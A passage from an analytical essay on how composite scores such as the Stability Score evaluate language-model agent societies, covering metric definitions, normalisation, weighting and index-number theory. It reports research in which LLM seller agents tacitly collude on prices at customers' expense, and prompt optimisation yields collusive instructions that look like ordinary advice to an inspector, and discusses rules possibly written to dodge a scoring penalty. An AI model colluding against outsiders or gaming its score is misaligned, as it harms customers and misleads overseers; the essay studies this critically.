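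The other reading is that the society lost something good that nobody had scored. The social category includes giving resources to another agent as well as sending messages, so gifts also nearly vanished, even though the fifth evolved rule is to share surplus. Another constitution, Altruistic Helper, scored only 0.22 because its agents gave resources to each other instead of depositing them. Messages may also have uses that a 40-turn building game doesn't test, such as warning others of a change or letting a human supervisor follow what the agents are doing.

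The theorem can't be used to choose between these readings, because an omitted attribute falls to its floor whether it is valuable or worthless. The later experiments help a little. In the public goods and trading games of Niranjani and colleagues, agents can send a message without giving up a contribution or a trade, and the evolved rules require them to broadcast every round. The search evidently has no general tendency to silence agents, and those in the grid world are most likely silent because a message uses up a turn. The seven rules do more than save turns, however. In the longer grid world, where messages didn't use up turns either, average productivity was 92 per cent with the rules and 62 per cent with no constitution.

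Some fairly easy tests would better show whether the agents' messages were useful. Researchers could read the messages and count how often one changed what its recipient did next. If that almost never happened, the messages were waste. They could also move the resources halfway through a game, or give one agent information that the others need, and see whether a silent society recovers more slowly than a talkative one. To test whether messages help a supervisor, they could ask people to explain the agents' behaviour from logs with and without messages. Kumar and colleagues report none of these tests. Most of the messages look like waste on the present evidence, but that evidence comes from a game in which agents had very little need to communicate.

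### How a definition of conflict can become a rule

Even a metric included in the score leaves things out, depending on how researchers define it. In their appendix, Niranjani and colleagues define conflict in the trading game as the number of deceptive proposals plus the number of rejected ones, divided by all proposals. Rejecting a bad bargain therefore counts against a society as much as offering goods one doesn't have.

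Two of the five evolved trading rules match the two halves of this definition. One forbids deceptive proposals, and its summary gives reducing conflict as the reason. Under the other, RejectOnlyIfCannotFulfill, agents should reject a proposal only if they lack the goods requested. Under a third rule, they should accept any offer of something they need if they can pay. None of the rules mentions price, so they favour giving nine units of cloth for one unit of timber if a trader needs the timber and has the cloth.

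Counting rejections as conflict plausibly shaped the rule. The prompt for the rewriting model described how each game was scored, so the model could have written the rule to avoid the penalty. But no controlled test shows this, and more acceptances could also raise productivity, which would favour the rule even if rejections carried no penalty. Testing this would require running several searches with rejections counted as conflict and several without, then comparing how often such a rule appears.

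The rule's effect on behaviour also looks small. Niranjani and colleagues report zero conflict in every trading run, but this is inconsistent with their published scores and productivity figures. Solving the formula for conflict using those figures gives an average of about 0.12 under the evolved rules, 0.14 with no constitution and 0.05 under voted rules.

The paper defines conflict in two incompatible ways for the public goods game. The main text defines it as free-riding within a team, while the appendix and the prompt for the search define it as tokens spent on punishment, divided by the total token budget. If a society punishes free-riders until they contribute, conflict falls under the first definition but rises under the second.

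The printed results fit the second definition. If nobody contributed anything, productivity would be exactly 0.5, and contributions can only raise it. Yet societies without a constitution averaged 0.48, so agents must have used punishment, the only action in the game that destroys wealth. Their scores also imply an average conflict of about 0.02. If conflict meant free-riding, it would be much higher, because these groups contributed so little.

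The evolved punishment rule limits each player to one token of punishment per round, as one would expect if punishment lowers the score by definition. But here too, there was a reason to limit punishment under either definition, because it also lowers productivity. Each token spent on punishment reduces the group's wealth by four tokens, counting the token itself. By the published formulas, this loss of wealth lowers the society's score about five times as much through lower productivity as through higher conflict.

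### Harm to people outside the society

Every metric in these experiments describes the agents themselves. This is harmless in a grid world with nobody else in it, but agents working in an economy have customers, suppliers and competitors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that collusion generally means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, warns that agents who cooperate while disregarding others can lower collective welfare.

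In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents sell competing products over many periods. In the main experiments, the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Each seller set a price and then saw its own sales and profit, but could not talk to its rivals. Keppo and colleagues compared the resulting prices with the competitive level, at which no seller could gain by changing its own price for a single period.

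| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two, told to maximise short-term profit | about 0% |
| Two, told to maximise long-term profit | 22% |
| Three, long-term | 36% |
| Four, long-term | 11% |
| Five, long-term | 3% |

The patient sellers often explained their prices as a way to avoid a destructive price war. If someone scored the sellers as a society, with profit as productivity, solvency as survival and price cuts as conflict, the two patient sellers would score higher than the two impatient ones, and their customers would pay for the difference. The collusion breaks down easily. The increase was 10 per cent with one patient and one impatient seller, and 7 per cent with unequal access to market data. Newer models can collude as well. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that markets of Gemini and Claude agents shifted gains from consumers to firms.

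Adding the buyers' welfare to the sellers' doesn't always reveal harm to the buyers. In one market studied in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), buyers take 1,000 units per period at the lowest price. A unit is worth 0.36 to them and costs 0.10 to make, so total welfare is always 260. At a price of 0.15, the buyers gain 210 and the sellers 50. At 0.30, the buyers gain 60 and the sellers 200. A score based on total welfare would be the same at both prices, so the researcher has to measure the buyers' share separately.

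An optimiser can also strengthen collusion that nobody asked for. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, ran a search similar to the one for a constitution. Two sellers running on GPT-5.2 shared a set of strategic instructions, which a language model rewrote over three rounds to raise their combined profit. Total profit did not change significantly, but each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (p = 0.03). The evidence is thin, since it comes from four training markets and one significant comparison. The final instructions told the sellers to avoid matching a rival's price exactly, keep a steady discount, and stop experimenting once a price works. These rules read like ordinary business advice, and a reader inspecting them would find no agreement to fix prices.

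### When a measured score ranks outcomes correctly

A partial or indirect measure can still be good enough. An optimiser needs only the right ranking, so the measure may differ from true welfare as long as it puts outcomes in the same order. Hall and colleagues state the condition for this. Let J(x) list the true cost of outcome x to each agent, let s(x) list the measured costs, and let F be the rule that combines them. The measure is consistent over a set of outcomes if, for every pair x and y in the set,

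F(J(x)) ≤ F(J(y)) exactly when F(s(x)) ≤ F(s(y)).

This must hold for every rule F that the chosen kind of comparability allows, so the requirements on the measure depend on how the researcher compares agents. A sum works if each agent's measured cost equals its true cost times a factor common to all agents, plus a constant that may differ between agents. The rule that considers only the worst-off agent works if measured cost is the same increasing function of true cost for every agent. The product rule also allows the factor to differ between agents, because it uses only each agent's savings relative to a benchmark outcome.

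For example, suppose outcome x gives two agents losses of 1 and 4, and outcome y gives them losses of 3 and 1. The sum is lower for y, at 4 rather than 5, so y ranks higher. If the measure doubles the first agent's losses, the sums become 6 for x and 7 for y, and x ranks higher. The worst-off rule also switches from y to x. With a benchmark outcome that gives each agent a loss of 5, the products of the agents' true reductions in loss are 4 for x and 8 for y. Doubling the first agent's losses, including its loss in the benchmark, changes these products to 8 and 16, so y still ranks higher.

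Hall and colleagues apply this to the electricity grid, whose operator can't see how much each small producer loses when its output is cut. If the operator uses the product rule with zero exports as the benchmark, measuring exported power correctly ranks the outcomes in which every producer exports something. The ranking isn't guaranteed to be right for other outcomes. This limit matters with an optimiser, which may well find its best score among outcomes that nobody checked.

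When a measure fails the condition, Hall and colleagues recommend relying on weaker comparisons between agents, changing the rule or its benchmark, or improving the measure. Researchers can't yet apply the test to the Stability Score because it doesn't measure how each agent fares. They would first have to decide what makes the agents, and any outsiders they affect, worse off, and then record it for each of them.

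## Putting different metrics on one scale

The researcher in the mill example used fixed goalposts, but there are other ways to put metrics on one scale. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard manual on composite scores from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists nine ways to normalise a metric. Four of them cover most of what researchers do with agent societies.

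### Four formulas

Let x be the value of a metric in one run.

- **Fixed goalposts:** (x − L) ÷ (U − L), where L and U are goalposts that the researcher chooses in advance.
- **Min-max scaling:** the same formula, but L and U are the lowest and highest values among the runs under comparison.
- **Z-score:** (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation, both taken over the runs under comparison.
- **Rank:** the position of x in the ordered list, or the number of other runs it beats.

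Here are all four methods applied to the mill example, with the same weights as before:

| Method | Flour (160, 140, 100 and 80 sacks) | One more survivor is worth | One theft fewer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goalposts | 0.80, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 | 25 sacks | 2.5 sacks |
| Min-max | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 20 sacks | 4 sacks |
| Z-score | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | 22 sacks | 4.4 sacks |
| Rank (runs beaten) | 3, 2, 1, 0 | no fixed rate | no fixed rate |

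Constitution B happens to win under all four. But the trade-off rates differ, although nobody touched the weights.

Each method rests on a different assumption. Fixed goalposts assume that somebody can defend the two end values before seeing any results. Min-max scaling assumes that the best and worst runs in the comparison deserve a full score and a zero, so one extreme run can set the scale for all the others. In a training example from Domínguez-Torreiro's *Step 4. Normalisation* (2023), long-term unemployment in EU countries averages 2.15 per cent and ranges from 0.5 per cent to 7.7 per cent in Greece. Min-max scaling gives a country with the average rate 0.77 out of 1, because Greece's rate sets the bottom of the scale. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* warns that outliers can become "unintended benchmarks". One remedy it gives is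 winsorisation, which replaces an extreme value with the next most extreme one.

Using z-scores treats one standard deviation of any metric as equal in importance to one standard deviation of any other. Z-scores are common in AI training. For example, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on several rewards by computing z-scores for each reward across a group of answers to the same prompt, then weighting and adding them. As *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, a reward contributes nothing if every answer earns the same amount. This is harmless, but tiny differences are more of a problem. In a group of two answers, the z-scores are always −0.71 and 0.71, whether the gap between the rewards is large or trivial. For agent societies, this would mean that a difference of one theft between two runs could count as much as a difference of fifty.

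Using ranks means assuming that only the order matters. In the mill, the drop from 140 sacks to 100 counts the same as the drop from 160 to 140. The other three methods keep the sizes of the gaps, but they work only if equal gaps matter equally, which Domínguez-Torreiro tells his trainees to check. A researcher who thinks losing the last survivor is worse than losing the first of eight shouldn't put the raw head count into any of these formulas.

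### How a goalpost changes a weight

With fixed goalposts and a weight of w, one more unit of a metric adds w ÷ (U − L) to a weighted sum. Halving the distance between the goalposts therefore has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the weight. (Moving L also adds a constant to every society's score, which can't change their order.)

Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, call this implicit re-weighting and illustrate it with two actors, one emitting 3 tons of carbon and the other 8. If 8 tons scores 0 points and 3 tons scores 100, a weight of 0.25 puts the actors 25 points apart in the combined score. If the researcher instead decides that only zero emissions deserve 100 points, the same 5-ton difference is worth only 62.5 points, and the weight has to rise to 0.4 to keep the actors 25 points apart.

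The choice of upper goalpost can change a real ranking. The European Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index scores EU countries on 33 indicators, one of which is the share of businesses that use AI. In 2022 the upper goalpost for that share was 75 per cent, and Denmark had the highest share, at 24 per cent. Kelemen and colleagues lowered the goalpost to 39 per cent, which nearly doubled the indicator's effective weight. Denmark then overtook Finland for first place overall, and two pairs of countries lower down also swapped places.

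The Stability Score has the same sensitivity. In the first grid world, survival is the number of survivors divided by six, so one survivor adds 0.05 to the score, as much as 30 units of wood deposited in the shelter. Dividing by two, the number of survivors the Overseer allows, would be just as easy to defend and would make one survivor worth 90 units of wood.

The conflict metric varies even more. Niranjani and colleagues kept its weight at 0.2 in all their environments but changed what the weight multiplies. In the grid world, ten attacks or thefts count as maximum conflict, so each one lowers the score by 0.02. In the public goods game, punishment spending is divided by the total budget of 2,400 tokens, so players have to spend 240 tokens on punishment to lose the same 0.02. The scale also changes within the grid world. The limit stayed at ten events when the game grew from 40 turns to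 80, so a society that fights at a steady, moderate rate loses twice as much in the longer game.

### When a third option decides between two others

Min-max scaling has a further defect, which Hall and colleagues show with three options and two agents. The numbers are costs, so lower is better:

| Option | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 4 |
| y | 4 | 2 |
| z | 3 | 3 |

The rule divides each agent's cost by the range of that agent's costs over all the options, then adds the results. Both ranges are 2, so x scores 2/2 + 4/2 = 3, y scores 4/2 + 2/2 = 3, and they tie.

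Now suppose that the costs of z change to 1 and 8, while x and y stay as they were. The first agent's costs run from 1 to 4, a range of 3, and the second agent's from 2 to 8, a range of 6. Option x scores 2/3 + 4/6 = 4/3, and y scores 4/3 + 2/6 = 5/3, so x wins, although nobody's costs under x or y have changed. The second agent's high cost under z widened that agent's range, so each unit of the second agent's cost now counts half as much as a unit of the first agent's. If z had changed to 8 and 1 instead, y would have won by the same margin. Anyone who can add a poor third option can therefore determine which of the other two wins.

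Fixed goalposts avoid this because each option's score depends only on its own costs and two constants. With goalposts of 0 and 10 for both agents, x scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and y scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, whatever happens to z. Hall and colleagues treat the example as a breach of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on those two. They accept exceptions that the designer makes deliberately and can explain, such as measuring every option against a stated benchmark.

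Z-scores and ranks have the same defect. With z-scores, a third option changes the mean and standard deviation. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes a language model leaderboard on which adding Llama-2 changes the order of other models near the top. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses scores based on how many rivals a model beats. Such a score can fall when a rival trains on the test, even if the model's own results don't change.

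An evolutionary search keeps adding new candidates. If it used min-max scaling over all the constitutions tried so far, one unusually violent constitution in round 20 could change which candidate from the first 19 rounds was best. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by using fixed reference points: the amounts each project needs, the six agents at the start, and ten acts of conflict. Scores from different rounds are therefore on the same scale.

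### A poorer society with a higher score

Fixing the goalposts for one environment leaves open what to do when the environment changes. Niranjani and colleagues faced this question when they tested whether their evolved rules for the public goods game would still work when the incentives changed. They kept the rules, including the one to contribute all ten tokens every round, and lowered the pool's multiplier from 1.5 to 1.0 and then to 0.75. They ran ten games for each method at each multiplier.

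If everyone contributes ten tokens, each living player receives 15 tokens per round at the initial multiplier of 1.5, 10 when it falls to 1, and 7.5 when it falls to 0.75. If everyone keeps their tokens, each player has 10 per round at any multiplier, so at 0.75 the rule destroys a quarter of the group's income. Yet the evolved society's mean score rose from 0.470 to 0.475 to 0.477 as the multiplier fell.

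The lower multiplier barely changes the score because the productivity metric divides wealth by an upper goalpost, the wealth of a player who lives through all 40 rounds of full contribution. This goalpost shrinks with the multiplier. When everyone obeys the rule, wealth shrinks in proportion, so productivity stays at 0.75 and the score at 0.475. The small rise probably comes from players who break the rule, since holding tokens back makes the group poorer at a multiplier of 1.5 but richer at 0.75.

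Two other divisors are easier to justify. One is 15 tokens per round at every multiplier, which measures how well off the players are on a constant scale. The other is the most that a group can earn per player at the current multiplier, which is 10 tokens per round at 0.75, from keeping everything. The table shows the published scores, followed by scores recalculated from the published productivity of each run, with survival and conflict unchanged:

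| Multiplier and divisor | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, published (15) | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0, published (10) | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75, published (7.5) | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| 1.0, fixed at 15 | 0.313 | 0.343 | 0.350 |
| 0.75, fixed at 15 | 0.303 | 0.318 | 0.288 |
| 0.75, true optimum of 10 | 0.408 | 0.427 | 0.383 |

With the divisor fixed at 15, the evolved society's score falls from 0.470 to 0.288, which is consistent with the drop in players' average wealth from about 444 tokens to 226. With the true optimum as the divisor, the score falls only to 0.383, and a group that kept all its tokens would still get 0.475. Niranjani and colleagues call their divisor the Pareto-optimal wealth, which is correct at 1.5 but not at 0.75, where every player would be better off if nobody contributed.

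Niranjani and colleagues rightly stress that the evolved rules come first at a multiplier of 1.5 but last at 0.75. At 0.75 they fall behind the voted rules (p < 0.001) and no constitution (p = 0.003). All three methods have the same divisor at any one multiplier, and the reversal holds in both recalculations. The rule to contribute everything was good advice at 1.5 but bad advice at 0.75.

Comparing the published scores across multipliers is misleading. Niranjani and colleagues write that the scores of societies without evolved rules "rise sharply" as the multiplier falls, but the players in those societies also get poorer. Without a constitution, average wealth fell from about 284 tokens to 251 while the score rose from 0.332 to 0.513. An operator who watched only the evolved society's score would have had even less warning, since it hardly moved while the members lost half their wealth.

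The same figures cast doubt on a second conclusion, that voted rules follow the incentives. Niranjani and colleagues draw it because voting societies outscored those without rules at every multiplier. At a multiplier of 0.75, the best contribution is zero. The published scores and productivity imply that agents without a constitution contributed almost nothing and that their losses came from punishing each other. The voting agents mistakenly contributed roughly a third of their tokens but finished ahead because they punished less. Voting seems to have reduced punishment in these groups, but it didn't help the agents see that contributing was no longer worthwhile.

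### Caps

When a metric runs from 0 to 1, values beyond the goalposts are usually scored as 0 or 1. In the grid world, this means that attacks and thefts after the tenth don't lower the society's score.

The cap also changes what an average over several games means, because the program applies it to each game before averaging. Two games with ten fights each have an average conflict of 1, while one game with twenty fights and one with none have an average of 0.5, even though the total number of fights is the same. A constitution that occasionally leads to very heavy fighting can therefore score better than one that leads to steady, limited fighting.

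The search started from the Zero-Sum constitution, under which about a third of agents' actions were attacks or thefts and essentially every game reached the conflict cap. A rewrite that cut the fights from thirty to fifteen would have gained nothing on this metric. Raising negative totals to zero also hides improvements. With no survivors and conflict at the cap, productivity has to pass 40 per cent before the score rises above zero. This floor is in the formula but missing from the scoring code in the appendix, so it is unclear whether the search used it. The damage was small here because the first round produced a constitution that eliminated conflict. A search that could only improve in small steps might have stayed at the starting constitution.

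Some caps are sensible, such as one on wood when a 151st unit is no use to the shelter. The Human Development Index also excludes income above $75,000 per person, a ceiling that UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) describe as deliberate. A cap of ten fights is harder to justify, because an eleventh attack can still kill an agent. Raising the cap to forty would make later fights count, but each fight would then lower the score by 0.005 instead of 0.02 unless the weight rose as well. Another option is to measure conflict as c ÷ (c + 10), where c is the number of fights. Ten fights then count as 0.5, twenty as 0.67 and forty as 0.8, so the metric stays below 1 and every additional fight still lowers the score.

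## What the weights mean and where they can come from

A weight in a composite score, together with the goalposts, sets the rate at which one metric trades off against another, even though it looks like a statement of importance.

### Prices in the Stability Score

In the grid world, one more survivor adds 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05 to the Stability Score, and one attack or theft subtracts 0.2 × 1/10 = 0.02. One percentage point of productivity adds 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. One agent's survival therefore raises the score as much as 10 percentage points of productivity, and one attack or theft lowers it as much as losing 4 points does.

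An attack that kills its target lowers the score by both amounts, a total of 14 points. If the killing raised productivity by 15 points, the score would still go up, and the search would keep a constitution that instructed agents to kill. The formula allows this, though it is unlikely in the grid world because dead agents can't carry wood.

The principles that Kumar and colleagues gave for the weights don't settle these prices, and the price in real terms can change while the weight stays the same. In the public goods game, ten points of productivity are 60 tokens of average wealth at a multiplier of 1.5, but only 30 tokens at 0.75, because the upper goalpost halves. (The economist Martin Ravallion used the same arithmetic to work out the value that the Human Development Index implicitly places on an extra year of life.)

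### Weight and influence

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) shows that a metric's weight can be a poor measure of its importance in a composite score, although users tend to read it as one. A metric's influence on a ranking also depends on how much it varies and on whether it moves together with the other metrics.

In an extreme case, from the comparison by Niranjani and colleagues, survival was zero in every grid-world run and exactly a third in every run of the public goods and trading games. The survival term therefore added nothing to any score in the grid world and 0.1 to every score in the other two. Changing its weight from 0.3 to 0 or 0.6 would not have changed the ranking of societies within an environment or the gaps between their scores. Niranjani and colleagues acknowledge that the differences they found reflect productivity and conflict, not survival.

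To measure influence, Paruolo and colleagues use a statistic that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

influence of x = Var(E[y | x]) ÷ Var(y),

where y is the composite score and x is one of the metrics. One takes the average score of all the cases that share a value of x, sees how much those averages vary as x changes, and divides by the variance of all the scores. The result is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold x fixed. If the averages lie on a straight line, it equals the squared correlation between x and y.

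Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications have an influence of 7/9 and the other two have 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the other two, which must be a slip, since the influences of uncorrelated metrics add up to 1.) Equal variances don't guarantee equal influence. If all three have the same variance but teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7, those two have an influence of 0.66 each and publications have 0.23.

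The 2009 version of the Human Development Index shows the same effect in real data. Paruolo and colleagues analysed the 142 countries with complete figures:

| Indicator | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Adult literacy | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| School enrolment | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Income per person | 0.33 | 0.84 |

Enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but just as much influence. The four indicators are so strongly correlated that each ranks the countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". They also looked for weights that would make influence match stated importance in five indices. In four, the only solution included negative weights, so no sensible weighting could have achieved the importance the developers stated.

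The 30 grid-world runs that Niranjani and colleagues published are enough to calculate the squared correlations for the Stability Score:

| Metric | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Survival | 0.3 | 0 |
| Conflict | 0.2 | 0.77 |

Conflict has the smallest weight but almost as much influence as productivity, because it varied more from run to run and the societies that fought also built less. In the public goods game, the influence of productivity is above 0.99, so the score there measures little more than wealth.

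A weight can be worth having even if it has no influence in one set of results. Survival did matter in the first study, where the Zero-Sum society lost the 0.1 that the others earned for their two survivors. A metric's influence changes when other constitutions are compared, while the exchange rate between two metrics depends only on the formula. A researcher needs the exchange rate to know which trades would raise the score, and the influence to know which metrics separated the candidates. Neither supports the claim that survival makes up 30 per cent of the result.

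### How price indices get their weights

If a weight states how much one metric is worth relative to another, we need a way to find the right value. Economists who measure consumption can weight each good by what people pay for it. National statistical offices work from a large body of theory on this, which six international organisations set out jointly in the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025).

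An index number compares two periods in a single figure. Suppose a household buys only flour and cloth:

| | Flour | Price of a sack | Cloth | Price of a metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 sacks | 2 | 50 metres | 2 |
| Second year | 80 sacks | 4 | 80 metres | 2 |

The household has less flour and more cloth, so whether its consumption went up depends on the weights. The Laspeyres index values both baskets at first-year prices, which puts the first at 300 and the second at 320, a rise of 6.7 per cent. The Paasche index values both at second-year prices, which puts the first at 500 and the second at 480, a fall of 4 per cent. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two, √(1.067 × 0.96) = 1.012, a rise of 1.2 per cent.

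The case for using prices as weights is that they reflect how much a household values one more unit of each good. In the first year, a sack of flour costs as much as a metre of cloth. If the household valued another sack more than another metre, it would buy more flour and less cloth until the last sack and the last metre were worth the same to it. In the second year, a sack costs twice as much as a metre, so the household adjusts its purchases until the last sack is worth twice as much to it as the last metre.

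Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, gives the general result, known as Wold's identity. If a household gets the most it can out of its budget, then for every good i,

pᵢ ÷ Σ pₖqₖ = fᵢ ÷ Σ qₖfₖ,

where p stands for prices, q for quantities, and fᵢ for the marginal utility of good i, which is the extra benefit from one more unit of it. The prices are therefore proportional to the marginal utilities. They are evidence of trade-offs that people have made with their own money, which is much more than anyone can say for a weight of 0.3.

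This evidence has limits. A price measures the value of one more unit, and that value changes as the basket changes, which is why the two years' prices give different answers. The evidence also depends on the household having consistent preferences and acting on them. Diewert regards this as a major objection, but replies that people do buy more of a product when its price drops significantly, which is the behaviour the theory formalises. Market prices also reflect the preferences of those with money to spend, so they can't settle how much a poor household's needs should count against a rich one's.

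### Fisher's tests

Irving Fisher approached the choice of formula from another direction. Cruz e Silva and Almeida (2020), in *The Making of Index Numbers in the Early 1920s*, describe how he used a series of statistical tests to look for one formula that would be valid everywhere. Four of the usual tests are enough to show the difficulty:

- **Identity:** if no price changes, the price index is 1, and if no quantity changes, the quantity index is 1.
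- **Time reversal:** the index from the first year to the second, multiplied by the index from the second back to the first, is 1.
- **Factor reversal:** the price index multiplied by the quantity index equals the change in total spending.
- **Circularity:** the index from the first year to the second, multiplied by the index from the second to the third, equals the index from the first to the third.

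The Laspeyres index fails time reversal because it shows the household's consumption rising by 6.7 per cent from the first year to the second, and also rising by 4.2 per cent, from 480 to 500, when the second year is the base. The Fisher index passes this test. It also passes factor reversal, since its price index of 1.581 times its quantity index of 1.012 equals the ratio of spending in the two years, 480/300. Diewert (2020) concludes that the Fisher index seems to satisfy more of the reasonable tests for comparing two periods than any other formula.

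But the Fisher index fails circularity. Suppose that in a third year the household goes back to 100 sacks and 50 metres, with flour at 2 and cloth at 4. The Fisher quantity indices for the two steps are 1.012 and 0.932. Their product is 0.943, a fall of almost 6 per cent, although the household consumes the same amounts as in the first year.

No formula can pass all four tests. One can split any change into three steps: the quantities change to some chosen basket, then the prices change, then the quantities change again. By identity, the price index is 1 for the first and last steps. By circularity, the index for the whole change must then equal the index for the middle step. This holds for any basket, so the price index can't depend on what the household bought.

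Factor reversal contradicts that. If the household buys 100 sacks and 50 metres in both years, the quantity index is 1, so the price index has to equal the change in spending, 500 ÷ 300 = 1.67. If it buys 80 of each in both years, the price index has to be 480 ÷ 320 = 1.5, even though the prices are the same as in the first case.

Swamy (1965), in *Consistency of Fisher's Tests*, showed that index-number theory lacked a consistent set of rules for choosing a formula, and that at least two standard rules conflict with economic theory. Eichhorn (1976), in *Fisher's Tests Revisited*, found that even much weaker versions of the tests can't all hold together, although any smaller selection of them can. Statisticians therefore have to decide which test to give up.

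### The condition on preferences

The argument against the four tests lets the household buy any basket at any prices. A real household adjusts what it buys, and economic theory uses this to find a way out. Preferences are homothetic if the household would buy goods in the same proportions however much it had to spend. In that case one can write total spending as a price level times a quantity level,

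Σ pₖqₖ = c(p) × f(q),

where f(q) is the household's utility and c(p) is the lowest cost of one unit of utility at those prices. The ratio of c between two years is the price index, and the ratio of f is the quantity index. Together they pass all four tests, as long as the household chose its baskets to get the most from its money. The true quantity index also lies between the Paasche and Laspeyres figures, here between 0.96 and 1.067. The Fisher index even equals it exactly for one flexible family of utility functions, so nobody has to estimate the household's preferences.

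This part of the theory owes much to Samuelson and Swamy (1974), who acknowledged its weakness in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* by calling the assumption of homothetic tastes a "Santa Claus hypothesis". The assumption implies that a household whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything, including salt, and Diewert notes that the evidence contradicts this. In *How to Measure Living Standards and Productivity*, Oulton offers a way to calculate the index when tastes are not homothetic, but the result still depends on how people respond to prices.

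The dispute matters to anyone comparing many constitutions, because an optimiser that weighted each pair of candidates by prices taken from that pair could rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. The Stability Score's fixed weights prevent this. But Reddy and Plener (2006), in *The Choice of Index Number*, prove that an index has the properties desirable for meaningful and consistent comparisons only if it has a welfare interpretation that stays the same whatever the data. Fixing the weights makes the comparisons consistent, but the welfare interpretation has to come from another source.

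### Survival has no market price

The agents in the grid world never buy survival. In the trading game they exchange goods, so one could in principle work out how much cloth a unit of timber fetches, but even there nobody trades survival or the absence of conflict. Economists can estimate the price people put on a small risk of death from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but this method doesn't work for the agents because they earn no wages.

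A researcher could instead watch how much danger an agent accepts to deposit more wood. But the agent is following a constitution that the optimiser keeps rewriting, so its choices would partly reflect the rules that the score is supposed to judge. This is less of a problem for a price index, because a household's tastes are reasonably independent of the index that a statistician applies to them.

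Without prices, the weights have to come from another source. **Equal weights** are the simplest option. In the grid world, they would make one agent's survival worth 16.7 points of productivity instead of 10, and one attack would count as a loss of 10 points instead of 4. They are a reasonable default if nobody has a view about the metrics' relative value, but they depend on how the metrics are divided up. Counting attacks and thefts as separate metrics would give fighting half of the total weight instead of a third.

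**Statistical weights** come from the data. The usual method, principal component analysis, chooses the weights that make the combined score vary most. Applied to the 30 grid-world runs, it gives survival no weight because survival never varied, and it gives conflict about 1.8 times as much weight as productivity because conflict varied more. The method is good for summarising several metrics in one number, and it can reveal that two metrics are nearly duplicates. It can't justify a trade-off, because how much a metric varies has no bearing on how much it is worth. Paruolo and colleagues add that the weights are hard to interpret, and that the developers of an index of product market regulation replaced them with something simpler.

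Another approach, often called **benefit of the doubt**, gives each society the weights that make it look best, then divides its score by the highest score that any society gets with those weights. In the first grid-world study, three of the four constitutions would score 1 because they tie for the highest survival rate, and all the weight could go on survival. Zero-Sum does best with all the weight on productivity, and scores 26 ÷ 91 = 0.29. A society that scores below 1 even with its best weights has a better rival under every possible set of weights, which is a strong reason to reject it. But the method can't choose among the other three unless somebody limits the weights, and setting those limits requires the value judgements that the method was supposed to avoid.

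### Asking people

Researchers often ask experts to divide 100 tokens among the metrics by importance, but the formula uses the resulting weights as exchange rates between metrics. An expert who gives survival 30 tokens has probably not worked out how much wood the formula will treat as equal in value to one agent's survival.

It is better to ask experts about a trade-off and calculate the weight from their answer. Suppose an expert thinks one death is as bad as losing half of all the building work. A sixth of the survival weight must then equal half of the productivity weight, so survival needs three times the weight of productivity. In the Stability Score, survival has 0.6 times the weight of productivity. An expert in agent simulations may well know how badly a theft disrupts a project, which can support a weight on conflict, but has no special authority on how much survival is worth.

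*Composite Indices of Human Well-being*, a survey of about 40 years of such indices, suggests letting people help set the weights and letting the weights differ between countries and over time. This makes an index more relevant to each country's priorities, but it also makes countries harder to compare, since one can outrank another because of its weights alone. Constitutions would be harder to compare for the same reason if each society chose its own weights.

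**Stated preferences** come from surveys about hypothetical choices. In the mill example, a researcher could ask whether people prefer 100 sacks of flour with all eight agents alive or 110 sacks with seven alive, and then raise the second figure until they switch. Under the original score, they should switch at 125 sacks. If most people switch only at 180, the survival weight is too low for them. Such surveys can quantify a trade-off that no market covers and show how much people disagree about it. But respondents face no consequences for hypothetical answers, and the answers can depend heavily on the wording. The agents in Rehm's fishery, for example, approved far more expulsions when the ballot named no immediate victim. The researcher also has to decide whom to ask, since the owner of the agents, their customers and the agents themselves may weigh the trade-off differently.

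### Learning weights from choices

A program can also infer weights from many choices, without asking anyone to state them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) does this for a population whose members disagree. Each member compares pairs of records, which are sequences of situations and actions, and says which record is better overall and which is better on each value, such as safety or comfort.

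The program assumes that the members largely agree on what safety means but differ on how much it matters. It therefore learns one common scale for each value and several sets of weights. To fit them, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first record is

eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ),

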